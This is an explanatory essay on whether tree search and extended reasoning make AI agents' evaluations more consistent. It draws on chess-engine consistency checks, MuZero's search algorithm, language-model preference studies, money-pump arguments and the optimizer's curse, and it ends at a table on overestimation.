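# Whether search and extended reasoning make an AI agent's evaluations more consistent

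## What a consistent evaluation is, and what search and reasoning add to one

An AI agent that has to pick a move, a plan or an answer needs to estimate how good each option is. That estimate is its evaluation. Most current systems can produce one almost at once, in a single pass through a neural network that has learned something like a rule of thumb. They can also take longer, as when a chess program looks ahead through possible continuations before it picks a move, or a language model writes out pages of working before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation makes an agent's evaluations more consistent with one another, partly because "consistent" covers several different properties.

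A quick evaluation of a chess position can shift when it should not. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered without reasoning first. The researchers then flipped the board top to bottom, swapped the colours of the pieces, and gave the move to the other side. The rules of chess treat the two colours alike, so a position worth +25 should now be worth −25. Over the 482 pairs for which GPT-5.1 gave two ordinary scores, the second score differed from the negative of the first by an average of 217 centipawns.

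A network that learns chess from examples must also learn symmetry from them, and it often does so imperfectly. The chess model in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) was between 0.5 and 4.0 percentage points less accurate on puzzles when the boards were mirrored left to right.

Still, some of GPT-5.1's gap may have nothing to do with the colours, because Hu and colleagues asked about each board only once, and a model may score the same board differently the second time.

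### Three kinds of consistency

Repeat consistency means giving the same evaluation when the identical question is asked again. For example, a model that scores a position at +40 one day gives it the same score the next. Presentation invariance means giving the same evaluation when only irrelevant features of the question change, such as its wording or the order of the options. Coherence means giving compatible answers to different questions whose answers constrain one another. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and one that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 should give no rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3.

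An agent can have one of these properties and lack another. An agent that always picks the first option gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, but swapping the options flips its choice. Its preferences will also look circular if it is offered A or B, then B or C, then C or A. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the order or wording, gives answers that are repeatable and invariant but incoherent. An agent that ranks its options one way in English and in reverse in French has a coherent ranking in each language but fails presentation invariance completely.

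Real models show similar splits. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, made eight language models choose between pairs of values, such as security and achievement, with the setting that controls random sampling at zero. When Lee repeated questions three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6 percent of the time. Lee also presented each dilemma in five versions with the same structure but different stories, and all five choices matched in only 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases.

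Those two ranges aren't directly comparable, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. But that doesn't explain the whole gap. If answers varied only through independent noise of the size found in the retest, at least 80 percent of the sets of five would still be unanimous. A more serious concern is that the models wrote the stories, so a new story may sometimes have changed what was at stake.

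The main failure can instead be one of repeat consistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a study of narrowly fine-tuned language models, asked 20 factual questions in a neutral form and in two forms that carried an irrelevant cue. Wherever the answers varied much, they varied several times more within a single form than between forms.

A model can also be coherent and still have a strong position bias, meaning it favours an option because of where it appears in the list. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model emits, which left no room for reasoning. Eleven of the twelve ranked portfolios transitively in more than 95 percent of the relevant triples. The researchers then offered the same portfolio as both option A and option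 B. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had a perfect transitivity score of 1.000, put nearly all of its probability on one label.

Buchanan and Foster scored transitivity after presenting every pair in both orders and cancelling out the effect of position, so that result describes a corrected average, which can mislead. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, again without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. Reversing the order of the pair changed the resulting ranking, or the places where a ranking broke down, in 26 of 30 sets of questions. Averaging over order and severity produced a transitive ranking for four of the five models, but for three of those four, the ranking matched nothing the model had produced in any single set.

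Noise doesn't explain every circle of preferences either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b faced dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete. The study tested whether any single ranking plus independent random error could produce such patterns, and rejected that explanation for every model and dataset it covered.

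### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Nobody can look up the true value of most chess positions, or the true probability of an event in 2035. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general way round this. Find a relation P between inputs which guarantees that the correct answers stand in a relation Q. Then check whether the agent's own answers do. In symbols, an agent *f* is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

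P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A single violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. If a forecaster gives both an event and its negation a probability of 0.6, at least one of those numbers is too high.

The relation Q can take forms other than equality. For an event and its negation, Q requires the two probabilities to sum to one, and GPT-4 missed that sum by more than 0.2 on 10.9 percent of 175 such pairs. For bail decisions, Q is an inequality, since a worse criminal record should never improve a suspect's chance of bail. GPT-3.5-turbo broke that rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, refusing bail on the original record but changing its decision on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues also tested whether randomness explained the models' shifting answers to paraphrased forecasting questions. They asked the exact same question four times and found that randomness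 accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

Passing the test proves very little, because an agent that returned zero for every chess position would satisfy every symmetry of the board. The test also depends on P guaranteeing the equivalence it is meant to guarantee. A left-right mirror image of a chess position is strictly equivalent to the original only if neither side can still castle, and in 349 of the 500 mirrored pairs that Hu and colleagues used, castling was still possible in the original. They therefore kept only pairs that a strong engine scored almost alike, which makes the equivalence approximate. The colour swap gives an exactly equivalent position even when castling is possible. Even Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, fails some exact checks like this.

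What counts as a legitimate P depends on which features of a problem matter. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) write a decision problem as a pair (x, z), where x is everything that affects the payoffs and z is the rest of the presentation. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The size of the sum, the permitted offers and the consequences of refusal belong to x, while the proposer's label, such as "Employee 47" or "Player A", belongs to z. A context-bound heuristic is a rule of thumb that responds to z.

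Such a heuristic must sometimes make the agent act worse than it could. Suppose each x has exactly one best way to act, B(x). If the agent acts differently under (x, z₁) and (x, z₂), at most one of the two behaviours can equal B(x), so at least one is worse than B(x). This is the P-and-Q test again, with "same x" as P and "same behaviour" as Q.

The assumption of a single best action matters because switching between two equally good options does no harm. Buchanan and Foster make this point about their identical portfolios, where the investor ends up with the same holding whichever label the model picks. Position bias does harm when the options differ and the bias is strong enough to override the difference, as the rankings of moral violations suggest it can be.

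Wording can also have a large effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) described the same risky choices either by what would be saved or by what would be lost. When the models had no further information to read, they picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording.

Deciding whether something is x or z often takes judgement. The order of two options is plainly z, but the severity of a moral violation may be x. Wasson and colleagues leave it to moral experts to decide whether severity should change a ranking.

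### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

Consistency and accuracy come apart most clearly when one splits an agent's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the truth. Variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. For squared error the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true chance of winning from some position is 0.60. One agent answers 0.40 every time, so its bias is −0.20, its variance is zero, and its mean squared error is 0.04. Another agent answers 0.40 half the time and 0.80 the other half, so its bias is zero, and its variance and mean squared error are both 0.04. The two agents are equally inaccurate by this measure, even though the first is perfectly consistent. The first agent could also give 0.40 for the mirrored board and pass that check. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either,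 since an agent that ranked every option exactly backwards would still satisfy transitivity.

Near-perfect repeatability can be a warning sign. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), two models each scored the same 89 machine-written passages five times. Claude Opus 5's scores for a passage typically spread over about 0.7 points. Claude Sonnet 5's scores showed almost no spread, mainly because it kept giving zero.

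Whether a heuristic shows up as bias or as variance depends on what the experimenter varies. Suppose an agent adds 0.10 to the value of whichever option comes first and subtracts 0.10 from the other. If an option truly worth 0.60 always comes first, the agent reports 0.70 every time, which is pure bias. If the order is shuffled, the same agent reports 0.70 half the time and 0.50 the other half, which is pure variance. This matters for reading the literature because studies differ in what they vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures "error-incoherence", the share of total error that comes from variance. Some of its experiments changed the worked examples in the prompt from one attempt to the next, while other studies repeat the prompt exactly.

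The same split applies to coherence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked models directly for the probability of a claim, then asked for the probability that its source is careful and the probability of the claim if the source is careful or careless. Probability theory determines how the second set of answers must combine, so any gap between the combined result and the direct answer is an incoherence. Potash worded some questions three ways to separate gaps that varied with the wording from gaps that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale. Once Potash removed the effect of rewording, GLM's estimated gap fell to 0.11, with a margin of error that reached zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Asking GLM several times and averaging should therefore make most of its answers coherent, but Gemini's would remain incoherent.

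### Looking ahead, reasoning and voting

An agent can spend extra computation in several ways, and they act on its evaluations differently.

Tree search looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and uses the estimates it finds there to evaluate the present choice. Leela Chess Zero uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A policy prior (the network's immediate guess at which moves are good) steers the search towards promising lines, and a value network estimates how well the game will turn out from the positions along them. The engine averages those estimates for each available move and takes the value of the best move as the value of the position.

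Extended reasoning is text that a language model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to do this at length, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. The model may compare alternatives or revise an earlier step, but the same network that made the quick judgement also writes the reasoning.

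Majority voting samples several reasoned answers to one question and returns the most common one. The literature also calls it "self-consistency", which is misleading because the winning answer may still change with the wording or contradict the winning answer to a related question. Voting can reduce variation between attempts, but it doesn't correct a steady bias. It also differs from averaging. For the agent that answers 0.40 or 0.80, the average of many attempts is close to the true 0.60, while a vote always returns 0.40 or 0.80.

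### What incoherent preferences can cost

The standard account of coherent preference is expected-utility theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, derives it from four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is combined in a gamble with the same third outcome at the same odds. For example, someone who prefers Rome to Oslo should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying home. Continuity excludes infinitely large differences in value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C must be better than B when the chance of A is high enough,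 and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough. An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranked gambles by their average utility.

The best-known argument that an agent should satisfy them is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently holds A. It will swap A for C, and then C for B. Since it prefers A to B, it will also pay a small sum to swap B for A. The agent now holds what it started with but has less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Buchanan and Foster note that when an AI system buys and sells on someone's behalf, that person bears the loss.

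Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both steps of the money pump argument, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. The classic argument also covers only strict cycles, and preferences can fail transitivity in other ways, for instance when an agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but not between A and C. Completeness is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require an agent to have a view on every pair of options, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

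The most practical objection to money pump arguments is that an agent who foresees the whole sequence will refuse the first trade. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes Gustafsson's reply, which is that more elaborate pumps can exploit agents with foresight, provided that what is rational at each point depends only on the choices still ahead. An agent that remembers its earlier trades and takes them into account can avoid these pumps. That defence is weaker for a language model that handles each offer in a fresh call with no record of the previous ones, because it has neither the memory nor the foresight.

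### What extra computation might do

One camp regards the quick evaluation as a rough heuristic that extra computation corrects. A search replaces one guess about a distant outcome with many guesses closer to the end of the game, and written reasoning can replace a reaction to the wording with arithmetic. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on the four axioms and found that the models satisfied them more often when their "thinking" mode was on. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, report that the order of two gambles hardly affects the choices of reasoning models but strongly affects those of conversational models.

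The opposing view starts from the fact that search and reasoning rely on the same learned judgements they are meant to correct. A search that selects the highest estimate will tend to find positions that the value network overrates. A longer chain of reasoning has more points at which two attempts can diverge. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variation between attempts.

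Both camps may also be right, but about different problems. Reasoning can find x and discard z when the options have a payoff to calculate. In a choice without one, such as between loyalty and fairness, calculation may have nothing to settle, and the reasoning may only elaborate on whatever the presentation first suggested. When Dong and colleagues redescribed economic games without changing the payoffs, step-by-step reasoning made the models' behaviour carry over better on average, but in some cases it didn't help.

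## The case that tree search corrects learned heuristics

A chess network trained on past games learns patterns that tend to go with winning, such as extra pieces or a safe king, but it can also learn patterns that went with winning in those games only by coincidence. A single pass through the network evaluates only the current position and can't separate the two, but looking ahead sometimes can. If the network scores a position as lost when one of the legal moves gives checkmate, a search that tries the move reaches a finished game, whose value comes from the rules rather than the network.

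For a game that must end, this reasoning leads to a guarantee. Suppose two players take turns, and whatever one gains the other loses. Let V(s) be the value of position s to the player about to move, and let sₐ be the position after move a. The correct values satisfy

V(s) = maxₐ [ −V(sₐ) ],

with the rules fixing the value of finished games. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, point out that an agent could start from any values, apply this equation to every position over and over, and reach the exact values after at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves. By then nothing remains of the starting heuristic. Two equivalent boards have the same exact value, so the agent's evaluations of them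 would agree too, and its preferences among moves could not run in a circle.

Chess has far too many positions for this, so practical programs search a small part of the tree and use a value network where the search stops. Monte Carlo tree search has a similar guarantee: its values approach the exact ones as the search grows without limit. But its usefulness in practice depends on how fast the heuristic's influence fades within the amount of search a program can feasibly run.

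### How MuZero searches

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched in much the same way but used the real rules to determine the result of each move. MuZero's combination of Monte Carlo tree search with a learned policy prior and value network is still the dominant design for game-playing agents.

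MuZero replaces the rules with three networks. The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy prior and a value. Training only requires the rewards, priors and values computed from hidden states to be accurate, so the hidden states don't have to resemble a board. The search uses this learned model, so it can be no better than the model.

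A search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the present state and moves down the tree, choosing at every state s the action a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of earlier simulations that took action a in state s, and P(s,a) is the policy prior. N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen an action in s, and N(s,a) is the number of times it chose a. The constant c sets the weight of the prior. The search therefore tends to choose an action if its results have been good, or if the prior favours it and it has not been tried much.

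*A0C* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) explains that without the 1 in the denominator, an untried action would have an infinite score, so the search would have to try every action at least once, including those that already look poor from past experience. MuZero uses a slightly different formula. It rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, and its c starts at 1.25 and rises with the number of visits, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

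When a simulation reaches an action that the search has never tried, the tree expands. The dynamics network predicts the new hidden state, the prediction network evaluates it, and MuZero adds it to the tree. The new value then travels back up the path. At each step MuZero combines it with any rewards collected on the way to get a return G, and updates the average and the count:

Q ← (N · Q + G) / (N + 1),  N ← N + 1.

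After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action with probability proportional to its number of visits. Visit counts are a steadier guide than average values alone. One high evaluation leads the search to visit an action more often, and if that evaluation was a fluke, the extra visits bring the action's average back down.

MuZero also trains on the results of its own searches. The policy prior learns to match the search's visit counts. The value learns to match the final result in board games, and in Atari games the rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of later rewards. If a search shows that the prior underrated a move, training raises the prior for that move, and the next search starts from a better guess. By the end of training on Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the prior alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that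 the prior had absorbed the benefits of search.

### A worked example with two moves

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. The prior P is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, but each time the search tries a move, it gets a value of 0.1 for A or 0.5 for B. Let c be 1.25, and let Q start at zero for an untried move. Then c · P is 1 for A and 0.25 for B.

The first four simulations go to A because the prior favors it. By then A's score has dropped to 0.1 + 1 × 2/5 = 0.50, while the score of B, still untried, has risen to 0 + 0.25 × 2/1 = 0.50. Once the search tries B and finds a value of 0.5, it visits B more often, and after 10 simulations each move has five visits. After 100, B has 77 and A has 23. Setting the two scores equal and solving gives about 78 visits for B.

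The prior has less influence as the search goes on because A's visits grow only with the square root of total visits. After the 800 simulations MuZero used for board games, B would have about 91 percent of the visits.

The same formula shows what happens when an irrelevant feature changes the prior. Suppose the two moves come up on a mirrored board, and the network has learned the symmetry badly, so it gives A a prior of 0.2 and B a prior of 0.8. The values of the moves stay the same.

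| Simulations | B's share of visits, prior 0.2 | B's share of visits, prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 77% | 96% |
| 800 | 91% | 98% |

Before any search, the two boards lead to opposite choices, and their priors differ by 60 percentage points. After 100 simulations, both favour B, and their visit shares differ by 19 points. After 800, the difference is 7 points. In this example, search restores presentation invariance even though no one taught the network the symmetry.

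Search corrects the prior in this example because mirroring the board didn't change the two values. If mirroring had swapped them as well, the search would have favoured B on one board and A on the other, and each further simulation would have strengthened that preference. Search therefore gradually corrects errors in the prior fairly reliably, but it corrects errors in the values only if they cancel out or if the tree reaches positions where the network is more accurate.

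### Why averaging might cancel errors

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that value errors tend to cancel in AlphaZero. For at least four decades, the strongest chess programs had relied on minimax search, which assumes that each side always plays its best move. Minimax takes the value of the current position from a single position at the end of the best line, so if the network badly misjudges that position, the error passes straight to the root. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations it finds below each move, so the network's overestimates of some positions partly offset its underestimates of others.

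Suppose 100 positions are all truly worth 0.50, and a network evaluates them with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of the 100 evaluations will usually be within about 0.01 of the truth, but the highest will be around 0.75. A program that picks the highest is therefore likely to overestimate that position's value by about 0.25, and the error grows as the program examines more positions.

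The argument depends on the errors being independent. A network that overrates every position with an exposed enemy king will overrate most of the positions below a move that exposes the king, so averaging their evaluations does not remove the error. Averaging also distorts the evaluation of a good move, because the positions below it include many that follow from bad replies. The selection formula reduces this distortion by sending more visits to the better replies, but the closer the search comes to following only the best line, the more it behaves like minimax.

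AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, randomly rotated or reflected each position before its network evaluated it, which made the network's errors less alike. This worked because the rules of Go don't change when the board is rotated or reflected. If the network misjudged a shape only in some orientations, averaging over many evaluations reduced the error. AlphaZero dropped this step because chess and shogi lack those symmetries.

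Silver and colleagues' match results fit their argument but don't isolate the effect of the search method. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the minimax program Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and it gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. However, the two programs also had very different evaluation functions and ran on different hardware.

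More recent evidence suggests that minimax works better with neural networks than the argument implies. Boige and colleagues ran minimax on Connect Four using only learned values, and looking further ahead reduced mistakes for both value networks they tried. They suggest that errors might not pile up in games with alternating turns because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other player one move earlier, so successive errors may partly offset each other. They did not test this hypothesis.

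### Where the benefit of search comes from

Search can help an agent while it learns or while it acts. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by switching off parts of MuZero's search. They trained each variant on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robot control and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 percent and the full MuZero gets 100 percent.

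| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead during training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy prior should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the gain came from search during training. Searching at the moment of decision added little on most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. When trained agents ran up to 625 simulations per decision, their median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual, smaller search. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

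The study also shows how much the search depends on the prior. When the researchers replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and then takes the one with the highest value, performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban the agent did much worse than if it had followed the prior without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network is least accurate on actions the prior would rarely choose, which breadth-first search examines along with the rest. If so, the prior that search corrects also keeps the search away from positions where the value estimates are unreliable.

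These experiments measured reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about consistency. They suggest that a trained agent's quick judgement may already include much of the correction that search could provide. If so, a small difference between the agent's choices with and without search is not evidence that search was useless.

Boige and colleagues' results come close to reversing the finding about training. They compared AlphaZero with an agent that learns values by looking just one move ahead. For each position it meets in self-play, this agent evaluates the result of every legal move and trains its network towards the best evaluation. They checked both agents' values against the true values from perfect solvers for Connect Four and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero's value network became more accurate as its search during training increased from 32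 to 512 simulations per move, but the one-move agent's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's at every setting.

One likely reason is that the networks learn from different signals. AlphaZero's value network learns from the final results of games, which Moerland and colleagues describe as unbiased but high in variance, since a single late blunder changes the result for every position before it. The one-move agent learns from the equation that opened this section, which correct values must satisfy. Its training is therefore also a kind of search, very shallow but repeated over millions of positions.

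However, deeper search still helped during play. With one step of lookahead, the new agent roughly matched AlphaZero with 512 simulations on Connect Four and beat it on Hex. On the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when its search used the new agent's values instead of its own. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for deciding where to use computation during play than for learning good values.

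The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hamrick and colleagues mostly studied single-player tasks, used a learned model, and measured scores. The 2026 experiments used the true rules of two-player games and directly measured how accurate the values were. Both found that search when choosing a move matters in Go, where a single move can decide a long sequence.

### Optimal play from poor values

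An agent that uses search can play well even if its value network misjudges some positions. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check the network against the true value of every legal position. With 25 simulations per move during training, AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally. Yet in some positions its value network confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could force a win, or the reverse. The reported figures imply that the error was near the maximum possible in about 4 percent of all positions.

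The errors were largest in positions that were rare or absent in AlphaZero's training. In some of these positions, the policy prior picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. The value network also gave different values to symmetric versions of the same position. Its values became more accurate when the researchers added a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each training position, choosing the copy whose evaluation differed most from the original's.

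Grupen and colleagues say that search "masked" these faults, which could mean two things. Search may have corrected the bad values, which is plausible in noughts and crosses because even a short search often reaches the end of the game. Or the agent may have played so well that it never entered the positions it misjudged. The study measured the network's values before search, so its results don't show which explanation is right. To find more faults in larger games, the researchers forced the agent to play the move it ranked lowest. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, they found 52,768 distinct positions near the end of the game with large value errors this way. Good results in ordinary play are therefore weak evidence that an agent's evaluations are consistent in positions outside ordinary play.

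### Testing a chess engine for consistency

Fluri and colleagues measured consistency after search and varied the amount of search. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), with 0 for a draw. They removed nearly all randomness from the engine so that its inconsistencies couldn't come from rerunning the same search. Each search covered 400 nodes (positions in the search tree), except in experiments that varied this number.

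They applied four checks:

- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the engine's own best move should leave the evaluation almost unchanged. The researchers ignored the tiny shifts that come from the game being one move nearer its end.
- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two sides' positions and the player to move should leave the evaluation the same for the player to move.
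- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, a rotated or reflected board is the same position, so its evaluation should match.

For the first three checks, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the last check they generated 200,000 random boards with four matching pieces on each side. They applied seven transformations to each board and recorded the largest difference. The table gives the percentage of positions where the two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

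| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 | < 0.01 |
| Recommended moves | 19.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Forced moves | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Position mirroring | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

A difference of 0.5 separates a certain draw from an even chance of a win or a draw. Differences that large were rare, but they still occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09 percent). Some failures would have lost the game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

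Leela did best on position mirroring, but search may have contributed little to that result. AlphaZero's network receives every board from the viewpoint of the player to move. If Leela's network does the same, swapping the colours barely changes its input. The board transformations combined unusual positions with seven chances to fail, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the checks.

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with searches of different sizes to see what search contributed. A search of one node returns the network's value with no lookahead.

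| Nodes searched | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

This is the most direct evidence that search makes an agent's evaluations more consistent. The first hundred nodes cut the differences above 0.25 by a factor of about 22. Further search helped less, and an eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

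If failures are proportional to the amount of search raised to the power −k, these factors give k = ln 3 / ln 8 ≈ 0.53 for differences above 0.05, and k = ln 6.6 / ln 8 ≈ 0.91 for differences above 0.25. Cutting failures a hundredfold from their level at 400 nodes would then take 100^(1/k) times as much search, which is about 6,100 times as much (2.4 million nodes) for differences above 0.05 and 160 times as much (64,000 nodes) for differences above 0.25. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and the power law is only approximate. For the smallest differences, k was just 0.12 between 1 and 100 nodes.

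The recommended-move check may also make search look better than it is. The engine's value for a position is the average over the tree below its best move. A second search that starts after that move evaluates many of the same positions with the same network, so the two results can agree even when both are wrong. Searches of rotated boards don't have this overlap, and there, raising the search from 400 to 1,600 nodes made differences above 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 only 1.3 to 1.6 times rarer, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times for recommended moves. The comparison is rough because the larger search covered only 50,000 boards, but it suggests that search improves agreement between rotated boards more slowly than agreement between successive positions.

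Stockfish, which uses minimax search, provides a second test. Fluri and colleagues ran one version, with a handcrafted evaluation function, at both 81,000 nodes and about 4.1 million, the number it needed to match Leela's playing strength. With the larger search, differences above 0.25 were about a third as common on three of the checks and a tenth as common on board transformations. The researchers also ran a version with a modern neural evaluation function at 81,000 nodes. It would beat the handcrafted version in most games at that setting, but it failed the recommended-move and mirroring checks about as often. It had half as many differences above 0.25 on forced moves and less than a third as many on board transformations. More search therefore improved consistency on all four checks, including the two on which the stronger evaluation function made little difference.

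All these failure rates come from positions that were not chosen to cause failures. The researchers also searched for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards, kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and then swapped and moved pieces to make new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the first run found up to 9 times as many large failures as random sampling did. A second run found a board whose evaluation changed by more than 1.0, half the scale, which random sampling never produced at that search size. An opponent who picks the positions can therefore expect to find far more of an engine's errors than these averages suggest, as attacks on Go programs had already shown.

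## The case that tree search enlarges the evaluator's errors

An engine's own search, like an opponent, can pick out positions that the engine misjudges. A tree search spends most of its simulations on positions with high estimates, and an estimate can be high because the position is good or because the value network overrates it. On this view, a larger search has more chances to find an estimate that is too high, and the agent then acts on it. In the earlier example with two moves, if B were worth 0 and the network's value of 0.5 were a mistake, extra search would make the choice worse, because B's share of the visits would still rise to 91 percent.

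### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate of the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

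Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be an option's true value and e its estimated value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then

eᵢ − vᵢ ≥ eᵢ − vⱼ ≥ eⱼ − vⱼ.

The first step holds because no option is truly better than j, and the second because no estimate is higher than i's. The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimate of j is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the error in the chosen option's estimate, must be zero or more on average.

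If all the options have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56s for two options, 0.85s for three, 1.54s for ten and about 2.5s for a hundred. These averages follow from the fact that the highest of n estimates is below x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is below x.

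An agent that evaluates a position by its best-looking move therefore rates positions partly by how many moves are available. If two positions have equal value and all their moves are equally good, but one has three moves and the other has ten, the agent will rate the second higher by about 0.69s on average. The search creates this inconsistency, which the evaluator alone might not have.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

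| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85s | 33% |
| 1s | 0.54s | 73% |
| 2s | 0.21s | 92% |
| 3s | 0.07s | 98% |

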